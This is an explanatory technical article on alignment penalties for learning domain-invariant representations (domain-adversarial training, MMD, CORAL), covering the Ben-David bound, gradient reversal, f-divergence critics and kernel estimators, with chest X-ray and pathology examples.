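# Adversarial, kernel and covariance penalties for learning invariant representations, and what invariance costs in accuracy

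## What an alignment penalty is and why one might help

An alignment penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows with the difference between the network's internal features on two or more sources of data. Researchers add one when they want a network to work equally well across hospitals, cameras, writing styles or groups of people. They hope that features that look alike across sources will support good predictions on all of them. Three widely used penalties are domain-adversarial training, which trains a second network to tell the sources apart; maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages under a kernel; and correlation alignment (CORAL), which compares covariance matrices.

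Alignment penalties address a problem seen with chest X-rays, where a network trained on one hospital's scans can do worse on another's. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on scans from different hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai scans and 0.717 on scans from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network trained on NIH scans scored 0.750 on new NIH scans and 0.695 on Mount Sinai scans. Neither network did significantly worse on scans from Indiana, but that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real drop.

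The team also trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image alone, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the system. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of NIH scans, so a network that recognises the hospital can predict the diagnosis fairly well from that alone, but this doesn't help at a new hospital.

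Larger and newer models have the same weakness. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 foundation models, large networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue, and found robustness deficits in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works, the hospital can be predicted from current models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. An earlier comparison, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), predicted the medical centre from one model's features with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

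Hospital information in the features is harmful when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) increased that correlation step by step while keeping the test set uncorrelated, and accuracy fell as the correlation rose. They also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes each hospital's own offset and scale from the features. It lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 settings, so making features look alike across hospitals can evidently remove useful information too.

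### The common objective

Divide the network into two parts. An encoder g turns an input X into a vector Z = g(X), called the representation or the features, and a prediction head h turns Z into a label. A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital. The source domain supplies labelled training examples, and the target domain is the one on which the model must do well. Napoli and White (2026), in *Order Matters*, give the usual objective, which in these letters is

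$$\min_{g,h}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(h(g(X_S)),\,Y_S\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(g(X_S),\, g(X_T)\big).$$

Here ℓ is the task loss on labelled source examples, D is a distance between the two feature distributions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is computed from the features alone, without labels.

Setting λ to zero gives empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on all the labelled data pooled. ERM is the baseline that a penalty has to beat, and penalties do not always beat it. On Spawrious, a benchmark of dog breeds shown against changing backgrounds, Napoli and White report an average target accuracy of 58.6% for ERM, 62.5% for CORAL and 67.5% for the domain-adversarial network (DANN). But on one of the benchmark's six splits the order reverses, with ERM at 62.6%, CORAL at 58.4% and DANN at 57.1%.

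At the other extreme, D alone would be useless as an objective. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that an encoder that maps every input to the same point makes any such distance zero. Such an encoder also erases everything the head could have used. The task loss keeps the encoder away from that solution.

People use this objective for three different purposes. In unsupervised domain adaptation the designer has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and wants low error on that particular target. *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading* (2026) is a hospital example: labelled tissue images from one site, unlabelled ones from another, and a correction that matches the means or covariances of their features. (It transforms frozen features directly, so no encoder training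 takes place.)

In domain generalisation, the target domain is unseen during training, so the designer aligns several training domains with one another, hoping that what they share will also hold in the target. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) gives this as the reason MMD penalties were carried over to domain generalisation. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) describes the aim as keeping stable features, which predict the label in every environment, and suppressing shortcuts, which predict it only under particular training conditions.

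The remaining purpose is to remove a nuisance or protected attribute, such as the scanner or a person's sex, and here there may be no target domain. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) treats all these cases in one framework, where a variable A stands for either the domain or the attribute. The same mathematics applies, but the criterion for success differs. Someone adapting to a target hospital values invariance only for the accuracy it brings there, while someone who must keep ethnicity out of a representation wants invariance for its own sake and may accept lower accuracy to get it.

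Sometimes the loss in accuracy is small. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, used an adversarial module to reduce hospital information in pathology features and largely kept the accuracy of disease classification. A practical limit of adversarial methods is that they generally require a label for the site each image came from (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026).

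### How two domains can differ

Whether alignment makes sense depends on what has changed between the domains. Suppose a scan has a single feature, light or dark, and the only classes are pneumonia and healthy. The table gives one source hospital and three possible targets.

| | Source | Target: covariate shift | Target: label shift | Target: conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light scans, among all scans | 50% | 20% | 32% | 50% |
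| Pneumonia, among light scans | 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Pneumonia, among dark scans | 20% | 20% | 6% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, among all scans | 50% | 32% | 20% | 50% |
| Light scans, among pneumonia cases | 80% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Light scans, among healthy cases | 20% | 6% | 20% | 80% |

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. For example, a light scan means an 80% chance of pneumonia in both hospitals. It defines label shift as a change in class proportions that leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. In that case, pneumonia looks the same in both hospitals but is rarer in the target, so a light scan there means a lower chance of pneumonia.

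Under conditional shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. For example, Zech and colleagues found that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its scans with inverted colours, so air appeared white.

These categories are harder to tell apart with real images. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, note that high-dimensional inputs from two domains may not overlap at all, leaving no shared input at which to compare the two labelling rules. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) fixes the definition by pairing source points with target points and comparing labels across the pairs. It finds the pairs through optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with as little total movement as possible.

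A representation Z has marginal invariance if its distribution is the same in every domain, and conditional invariance if its distribution within each class is the same in every domain. If Z is the brightness of the scan, the label-shift hospital satisfies conditional invariance (the last two rows match the source) but not marginal invariance, since 32% of its scans are light instead of 50%. The conditional-shift hospital satisfies marginal invariance but not conditional invariance.

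The standard penalties encourage marginal invariance. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), which combines an adversarial term with an MMD term, notes that both act on the marginal feature distributions. Matching the distributions within each class requires target labels or estimates of them.

The rule "light means pneumonia" is wrong on 20% of scans in the source. It is also wrong on 20% in the covariate-shift and label-shift targets, whose marginals differ from the source's, but it is wrong on 80% in the conditional-shift target, whose marginals match the source's exactly.

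### The Ben-David bound

The theoretical case for alignment rests on a result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They proved it for classifiers on raw inputs, and it applies to features once the encoder is fixed and Z takes the place of the input. For binary labels and any head h from a class H,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)\;+\;\tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)\;+\;J^*,\qquad J^*=\min_{h'\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

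The quantity on the left is the error rate on the target, which the designer wants to keep low and cannot measure without target labels. On the right, ε_S(h) is the error rate on the source, which labelled data reveal. The divergence d takes two heads from H, compares how often they disagree on source data with how often they disagree on target data, and is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. Unlabelled samples suffice to estimate it, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow. J* is the lowest joint error, source plus target, that any single head in H can reach. (Many papers write λ for J*; it has nothing to do with the penalty strength.)

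To prove the bound, let h* be the head that attains J*. On the target, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two heads disagree. By the definition of the divergence, this disagreement rate exceeds the one on the source by at most half of d. On the source, the heads can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

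The bound is often much higher than the actual target error. For the covariate-shift hospital in the table, with H containing every function of brightness, the rule "light means pneumonia" has a bound of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9, but its actual target error is 0.2. So the bound is better evidence about what matters for transfer than about how much error to expect. Its structure has lasted, though. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) derives a version with the same parts for a wider family of divergences, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds those parts recurring across the field.

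In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) turned the bound into a method for learning features that keep both the source error and the divergence low. In the common objective, the task loss lowers the source error and the penalty lowers the divergence, but neither lowers J*. Bouvier and colleagues call J* intractable in practice because it involves target labels.

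Suppose one target hospital is identical to the source and another is the conditional-shift hospital from the table. Both have 50% light scans, so no function of their unlabelled features can tell them apart, and every alignment penalty is zero for both. Yet J* is 0.4 for the identical hospital and 1 for the other, where any gain in accuracy on the source brings an equal loss on the target. J* also depends on the encoder, so training with a penalty can raise it unnoticed.

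### The critic class

What sets one penalty apart from another is the set of functions it uses to compare the domains, its critic class. A general form, which Bouvier and colleagues use under the name integral probability metric, is

$$D_F(S,T)=\sup_{f\in F}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_S[f(Z)]-\mathbb{E}_T[f(Z)]\,\Big|.$$

Each critic f assigns a number to every feature vector, and the distance is the largest gap between domain averages over all critics in F. The distance is zero for any two domains if F contains only constant functions, but if F contains every measurable function with values between 0 and 1, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

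Ben-David and colleagues point out that with the richest class of critics, no finite sample allows an accurate estimate of the distance for arbitrary distributions. They restrict the critics to classifiers of limited complexity, so that one can compute the distance by training a classifier. One labels the source examples 0 and the target examples 1, trains a classifier to separate them, and measures its error e on held-out data. Ganin and colleagues use 2(1 − 2e) as the estimate, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is never wrong. The error rates of Zech and colleagues' hospital detector give an estimate of about 1.998 for the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

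DANN keeps this design, and its critics are the functions that its discriminator network can represent. MMD takes its critics from a function space defined by a kernel. The choice of kernel matters a great deal. *CPDA* (2026) shows that MMD with a linear kernel compares only means, and that a linear comparison of centred products of features gives CORAL's covariance distance.

A zero penalty therefore means only that no critic in this set separates the two distributions. Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and +1 equally often in one hospital, and −3 and +3 equally often in another. Its mean is zero in both, so critics that compare only means give a zero penalty even though the spreads differ. For a small penalty to guarantee a small divergence in the Ben-David bound, the critics must include every pattern of disagreement between two heads in H, a condition that Bouvier and colleagues state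 explicitly. Critics that compare only means and covariances do not generally meet this condition.

### Three meanings of accuracy

The claim that invariance lowers accuracy is ambiguous unless we specify where accuracy is measured. Source accuracy is performance on new data from the training domain. Target accuracy is performance on the domain the model is being adapted to, and improving it is the purpose of adaptation. Joint accuracy covers both domains, and theorems usually express it through the joint error, which is the sum of the two error rates. A lower limit on joint error does not determine how the error is divided between the domains, so the target error can still be small if the source error is large.

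Zech and colleagues' results show how far apart these numbers can be. Their network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on the two test sets combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone. The combined AUC can be higher than both because it also compares sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other, and knowing the hospital helps rank those pairs. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A combined error rate at a fixed threshold could not fall outside the range of the separate rates, because it is their weighted average.

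The team then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the combined AUC was 0.739 and the Indiana AUC was 0.732. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the combined AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641, though Indiana had so few cases that the confidence intervals overlap. None of these networks had an alignment penalty. A penalty that removed the hospital signal would probably lower the combined AUC, and it might raise the AUC in Indiana.

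## Domain-adversarial training: a classifier that tries to tell the domains apart

The domain-adversarial penalty follows the Ben-David bound most directly of the three. Ganin and colleagues trained a classifier, the discriminator, to separate source features from target features, and trained the encoder to raise the discriminator's error.

### Turning an error rate into a distance

Let H be a set of classifiers that output 0 or 1 for each feature vector. The H-divergence is twice the largest gap between domains that any of them produces:

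$$d_H(S,T)=2\,\sup_{\eta\in H}\Big|\,P_S[\eta(Z)=1]-P_T[\eta(Z)=1]\,\Big|.$$

The divergence in the Ben-David bound is the H-divergence of a larger set, in which each classifier outputs 1 wherever two prediction heads disagree.

This definition leads to the proxy A-distance, the estimate given earlier as 2(1 − 2ε) for an error rate of ε. Suppose the discriminator, which should output 0 for source and 1 for target, is wrong on a fraction a of the source and a fraction b of the target. It then outputs 1 on a fraction 1 − b of the target and a fraction a of the source, a gap of 1 − a − b. If half the examples come from each domain, its error rate is ε = (a + b)/2, so the gap is 1 − 2ε, and the estimate is twice that.

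A single pair of hospitals can give all three values. An example is the pair from the discussion of critic classes, where the feature is −1 or +1 equally often in one hospital and −3 or +3 equally often in the other.

| Discriminator | Error ε | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best single threshold ("above 2 means the second hospital") | 0.25 | 1 |
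| Network that can test how far the feature is from zero | 0 | 2 |

Logistic regression fits a probability that only rises or only falls with the feature. The feature's mean is zero in both hospitals, so the best fit is flat and the classifier does no better than chance. The threshold correctly classifies every scan from the first hospital and half of those from the second, while a network with a hidden layer classifies every scan correctly. The simplest version of DANN uses logistic regression as its discriminator, so on these features it would give the encoder no signal for making the two hospitals more alike.

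### The objective and the gradient reversal layer

Let q(z) be the probability that the discriminator assigns to "source" for a feature vector z. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy,

$$L_d=-\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\log q(g(X))\big]-\mathbb{E}_T\big[\log\big(1-q(g(X))\big)\big],$$

and with L_y for the task loss on labelled source examples, the DANN objective is

$$\min_{g,h}\;\max_{q}\;\; L_y(g,h)\;-\;\lambda\,L_d(g,q).$$

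The discriminator lowers L_d, while the encoder lowers the task loss and raises L_d. Ordinary training software lowers one loss for the whole network, so this needs a trick. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. On the forward pass the layer leaves the features unchanged, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ:

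$$R_\lambda(z)=z,\qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dz}=-\lambda I.$$

No mathematical function has both properties, but software lets a programmer define the forward and backward passes separately. Suppose L_d rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in some feature, and λ is 0.5. The layer passes −0.2 back to the encoder instead of 0.4. Gradient descent then increases the feature, and the discriminator's loss rises. Without the minus sign, gradient descent would decrease the feature and make the domains easier to tell apart.

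In a typical training step, half of the batch comes from the source with labels and half from the target without them. The head makes predictions for the source half, the discriminator for the whole batch. One backward pass then gives the updates for the encoder, the head and the discriminator, in that order, with learning rate μ:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow\theta_g-\mu\Big(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_g}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_g}\Big)$$

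$$\theta_h\leftarrow\theta_h-\mu\,\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_h}$$

$$\theta_q\leftarrow\theta_q-\mu\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_q}$$

After training, the discriminator has no further use, and the encoder and head make predictions on their own.

Early in training the discriminator knows little, so its gradients are mostly noise. For their image experiments, Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ from 0 towards 1 as

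$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1,$$

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point, so the penalty is close to full strength for most of the run. They did not tune the schedule. Ganin and colleagues add that it applied only to the encoder's update. The discriminator trained at full weight from the start, to keep pace with the head.

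### What the encoder minimises

The proxy A-distance counts errors, but the discriminator trains on cross-entropy, and this changes which distance the encoder reduces. Hold the encoder fixed, and let p_S(z) and p_T(z) be the densities of the source and target features. Each z contributes p_S log q + p_T log(1 − q) to −L_d. The derivative with respect to q is p_S/q − p_T/(1 − q), which is zero at

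$$q^*(z)=\frac{p_S(z)}{p_S(z)+p_T(z)}.$$

In the label-shift hospital from the earlier table, 32% of scans are light, compared with 50% in the source. The best discriminator therefore gives a light scan a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.32) = 0.61 of coming from the source.

Let m be the average of the two densities, so that q* = p_S/(2m). Substituting this into −L_d gives

$$\max_q\,(-L_d)=\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,m)-2\log 2=2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_S,p_T)-2\log 2.$$

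KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the first density to the second over draws from the first. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the mean of the two KL terms. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap. It is about 0.017 for the label-shift hospital, so the two sets of scans are nearly alike by this measure.

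So with an optimal discriminator, the encoder minimises the task loss plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domains. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gives the same identity for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images by training against a discriminator. A suboptimal discriminator gives a smaller value of −L_d, so in practice the encoder minimises a lower bound on the divergence, and a low penalty may only mean that the discriminator is poor.

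### Why the signal can disappear

Suppose every source feature is at 0 and every target feature is at 10. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is log 2, its maximum. If the encoder moves the target features to 0.1, the divergence is still log 2, and it falls to zero only when the two points coincide. More generally, the divergence stays at its maximum whenever the two feature distributions do not overlap, however far apart they are, so its gradient is zero and gives the encoder no direction in which to move them.

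A real discriminator is smooth and imperfect, so some gradient usually remains, but it shrinks as the discriminator improves. Write q as the sigmoid of a score s. For a target feature, the encoder's penalty is log(1 − q), which changes with s at a rate of −q. The gradient passed back to the encoder is therefore scaled by 0.5 when the discriminator assigns equal probability to both domains (q = 0.5), but by only 0.01 when it assigns 99% probability to the target (q = 0.01), although the feature most needs to move in the second case.

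Arjovsky and Bottou proved a general version for GANs. When the two distributions lie on separate regions, there is a perfect discriminator that is flat on both. If the actual discriminator is within a distance r of the perfect one, in both its values and its slopes, the generator's gradient is smaller than M·r/(1 − r), where M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. They also froze a partly trained image generator and trained a discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes within 50 steps, even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and its images looked good.

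DANN's encoder can move both the source and target distributions, while a GAN's generator can move only the generated one. But the result about distributions that occupy separate regions doesn't depend on how they were produced, so it applies to features as well as images.

An easy remedy is to swap the domain labels in the encoder's loss. For a target feature, the encoder then minimises −log q, whose factor is 1 − q, or 0.99 in the example above. In *Transferability in Deep Learning*, Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) describe a 2017 method, ADDA, that does this, and note that the swap keeps the same fixed points while making the encoder easier to optimise. Ganin and Lempitsky had already tried swapping the labels and saw no significant improvement. In GANs, Arjovsky and Bottou found that the corresponding change makes training unstable.

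Another remedy is to add random noise to both distributions so that they overlap again. According to *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021), enough noise makes the ratio of the two densities well defined everywhere, and one can reduce the noise gradually during training.

### Wasserstein and f-divergence critics

The Wasserstein distance removes the problem at its root because it depends on how far apart the clouds are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. It also fits the general form for critics given earlier, with F containing every function whose slope is nowhere steeper than 1:

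$$W(S,T)=\sup_{\text{slope of } f\,\le\,1}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_S[f(Z)]-\mathbb{E}_T[f(Z)]\,\Big|.$$

The distance is 10 for clouds at 0 and 10, and 0.1 for clouds at 0 and 0.1. In both cases the best critic has a slope of 1 everywhere between the clouds, so the encoder gets a gradient of the same size however far apart they are.

The drawbacks are that training must enforce the slope limit and that the distance depends on the scale of the features. An encoder can halve the distance by halving every feature while the head doubles its weights to compensate. The domains remain exactly as easy to tell apart. Rescaling the features does not change the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

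*f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* takes a different approach, which its authors call f-DAL. It replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with any member of the family

$$D_\phi(S\,\|\,T)=\int p_T(z)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p_S(z)}{p_T(z)}\right)dz,$$

where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. For example, φ(x) = (x − 1)² gives the Pearson χ² divergence. To estimate any of these from samples, one trains a critic t to maximise

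$$\mathbb{E}_S[t(Z)]-\mathbb{E}_T[\phi^*(t(Z))],$$

where φ* is a function derived from φ. For Pearson χ² it is t²/4 + t.

Changing φ does not add any information about distance. Every divergence in the family depends only on the density ratio, so each takes one fixed value, possibly infinite, for all pairs of clouds that do not overlap. But the choice of φ does change the gradients. With Pearson χ², the source term is t itself, so its gradient does not shrink as the critic grows more confident. The target term does flatten out at t = −2, the critic's best output where there are no source features. In one digit experiment, the f-DAL team found that features became invariant almost within the first epoch under Pearson χ², sooner than under Jensen-Shannon.

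f-DAL also changes the discriminator. Instead of one output for the domain, it has the same architecture as the prediction head, with one output per class, and the penalty uses the output for whichever class the head currently predicts. The team shows that DANN is the special case in which the predicted class never varies. (Discriminators that condition on the class are mainly a response to features that match overall but not within classes.) The table gives average target accuracy in per cent.

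| Benchmark | DANN | f-DAL, Jensen-Shannon | f-DAL, Pearson χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (2 tasks) | 93.3 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Amazon product reviews (12 tasks) | 76.3 | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| Office-31, photos of office objects (6 tasks) | 82.2 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| Office-Home, drawings and photos of household objects (12 tasks) | 57.6 | 66.8 | 68.3 |

Most of the gain appears in the middle column, where the divergence is still Jensen-Shannon. On Office-31, the gain is 6.6 points with the new discriminator and another 0.4 with the switch to Pearson χ². The middle column's improvement over DANN is statistically significant on every benchmark except the digits. Some of that improvement could still come from differences in training, since the DANN figures for the reviews come from another team's paper.

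*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) identifies a gap between f-DAL's theory and its algorithm. The bound uses the largest absolute difference between the two averages, while the training objective uses the largest signed difference, which can be smaller. A revised χ² method improves only slightly on f-DAL's best averages, scoring 89.7% against 89.5% on Office-31 and 69.2% against 68.5% on Office-Home.

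### How strong the discriminator should be

The choice of discriminator determines what counts as invariant, as in the example of the two hospitals at ±1 and ±3. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest a discriminator made of two copies of the head, followed by a small network that learns whether their outputs differ. This design would detect every disagreement between two heads, as the Ben-David bound requires. In their experiments, though, they used a generic network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units (one layer of 100 when MNIST was the source), and described the choice as somewhat arbitrary.

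A large enough discriminator can memorise which training examples came from which domain, even if the two distributions are identical. The encoder would then be penalised for a difference that does not exist. Ben-David and colleagues limited their critics because of this estimation problem, which Jiang and colleagues note is common with deep networks. Testing the discriminator on held-out data would reveal the problem but not fix it, because the encoder's gradient comes from the training examples.

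Making the discriminator more accurate can also make it less useful for training the encoder. The derivation of the Jensen-Shannon divergence assumes an optimal discriminator, which suggests training the discriminator to convergence before each encoder update. Arjovsky and Bottou report that this fails in GANs, because the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. DANN updates all its networks at once, so its discriminator is usually short of optimal for the current encoder. *Domain Adversarial Training: A Game Perspective* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) shows that even with simultaneous updates, plain gradient descent can fail to converge unless the learning rate stays below a limit.

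The discriminator's error is hard to interpret. Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation tended to succeed when the source error was low and the discriminator's error was high, and they proposed monitoring both, since neither needs target labels. But the discriminator's error can also be high because it is too small or has not kept up with the changing features, and a new discriminator trained on the finished features may still identify the domain. Jiang and colleagues add that when the features form several clusters, as they usually do with many classes, the two distributions are not guaranteed to be similar even if the discriminator cannot tell them apart at all.

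### The original experiments

The first DANN results, from 2014 and 2015, used small networks and are mainly of historical interest. Ganin and colleagues began with a toy problem. The source set was 300 labelled points forming two interlocking crescents, one per class, and the target set was made by rotating such crescents by 35 degrees. A network with 15 hidden units learned to classify the source points but made mistakes on the rotated ones. With the adversarial penalty, the same network classified both sets perfectly.

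They then tested sentiment classification on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. For each of the 12 source-target pairs of product types, they used 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. To choose λ without target labels, they labelled the target reviews with the trained classifier, trained a second classifier in the reverse direction on those labels, and measured its error on held-out source reviews. DANN beat an otherwise identical network without the penalty on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Using a significance test, they estimated a 0.87 probability that DANN was better, but average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%.

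In a further test on the same reviews, the team replaced the original features with ones from mSDA, which learns features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies. The ordinary network's average accuracy rose to 80.3%, although mSDA increased the proxy A-distance between product types. Adding the DANN penalty reduced the distance and raised accuracy to 81.3%. These results complicate the theory because the larger gain came from mSDA, which made the product types easier to tell apart. The distances came from linear classifiers, so a stronger discriminator might find differences that they missed.

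The gains on images were much larger. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with a network trained on labelled target data as the upper reference.

| Source → target | No penalty | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) → MNIST-M (the same digits blended into colour photos) | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
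| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

DANN closed more than half of the gap on the first task and between 43% and 80% of it on the last three. The Office-31 experiments started from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.0% with Amazon product photos as the source and webcam images as the target. With digital-camera photos as the source and the same target, it rose only from 96.1% to 96.4%, because there was little left to gain. The penalty also improved the matching of pedestrians across camera networks on all eight pairs of datasets tested.

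DANN did not improve accuracy from MNIST to SVHN, which was about 25% without the penalty, although it had added 19 points from SVHN to MNIST. Before adaptation, the features of a network trained on SVHN, the more varied dataset, mixed the two domains fairly well, while those of a network trained on MNIST kept them strongly separated. The researchers think this probably explains the difference.

The discriminator's gradient also shrinks when separation is strong, so saturation is a plausible explanation. But the team did not report gradient sizes, and swapping the labels, which should have helped against saturation, made no significant difference in the earlier experiments. It's also possible that the features did move closer together but with the wrong digits matched, which would leave accuracy just as low.

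## Maximum mean discrepancy: comparing averages under a kernel

DANN has to train its critic, and the encoder's gradient depends on how good the current critic is. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by using a set of critics whose best member has a simple formula. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed MMD in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

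### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel is a function k(z, z′) that scores how similar two feature vectors are. Most alignment penalties use the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets the scale. Two vectors at a distance of σ have a similarity of 0.61, and at 3σ it is only 0.01.

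A similarity score k(z, z′) is a kernel only if it equals the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′) for some map φ from feature vectors to longer (possibly infinitely long) vectors. For example, if z is a single number and φ(z) = (z, z²), the kernel is zz′ + z²z′². For the Gaussian kernel, φ(z) has infinitely many entries, but the method doesn't need to compute them because it uses only inner products, which k gives directly.

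The mean embedding of a domain is the average of φ(Z) over that domain, written μ_S for the source and μ_T for the target. MMD is the distance between these two embeddings. If φ(z) = (z, z²), the embedding consists of the mean and the mean square, so two distributions with the same mean and variance have the same embedding.

This is a case of the general critic formula. The critics are the functions f(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩ whose weight vector w has a length of at most 1. The gap between the domain averages of f is ⟨w, μ_S − μ_T⟩, which is largest when w points in the direction of μ_S − μ_T, and the gap is then exactly ‖μ_S − μ_T‖. The best critic, or witness function, is therefore proportional to

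$$f^*(z)\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_S[k(z,Z)]-\mathbb{E}_T[k(z,Z)].$$

The witness function is positive where source features are denser than target features, after blurring both over a distance of about σ, and negative where target features are denser. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, while the normal density is higher on the shoulders in between. The witness function has one sign at the peak and in the tails, and the opposite sign on the shoulders.

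### Squared MMD and its estimators

Expanding the squared distance between the embeddings gives three inner products of averages. Each of them is an average of inner products, and so an average of kernel values:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(Z_S,Z_S')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Z_T,Z_T')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Z_S,Z_T)].$$

The primes mark a second, independent draw from the same domain. Squared MMD is the average similarity within the source plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

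In the earlier example, the first hospital's features are at ±1 and the second's are at ±3. With σ = 1, two draws from the first hospital coincide half the time (similarity 1) and are otherwise 2 apart (similarity 0.135), so their average similarity is 0.568. Two draws from the second hospital either coincide or are 6 apart, for an average of 0.500. Draws from different hospitals are 2 or 4 apart, for an average of 0.068. Squared MMD is therefore 0.568 + 0.500 − 2(0.068) = 0.93, out of a maximum of 2.

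With source features s₁, …, s_n and target features t₁, …, t_n, the simplest estimate puts sample averages in place of the expectations:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_b=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,s_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(t_i,t_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,t_j).$$

This estimate is biased upwards, because the within-domain sums include each feature's similarity to itself, which is always 1. The unbiased version leaves those terms out:

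$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\big[k(s_i,s_j)+k(t_i,t_j)\big]-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,t_j).$$

For two identical domains, the biased estimate averages 2(1 − a)/n, where a is the average similarity of two independent draws. With standard normal features, σ = 1 and 32 examples per domain, this average is 0.026. Minimising the biased estimate also slightly pushes the encoder towards bunching its features together, since bunching raises a. The unbiased estimate averages zero for identical domains, so it is sometimes negative.

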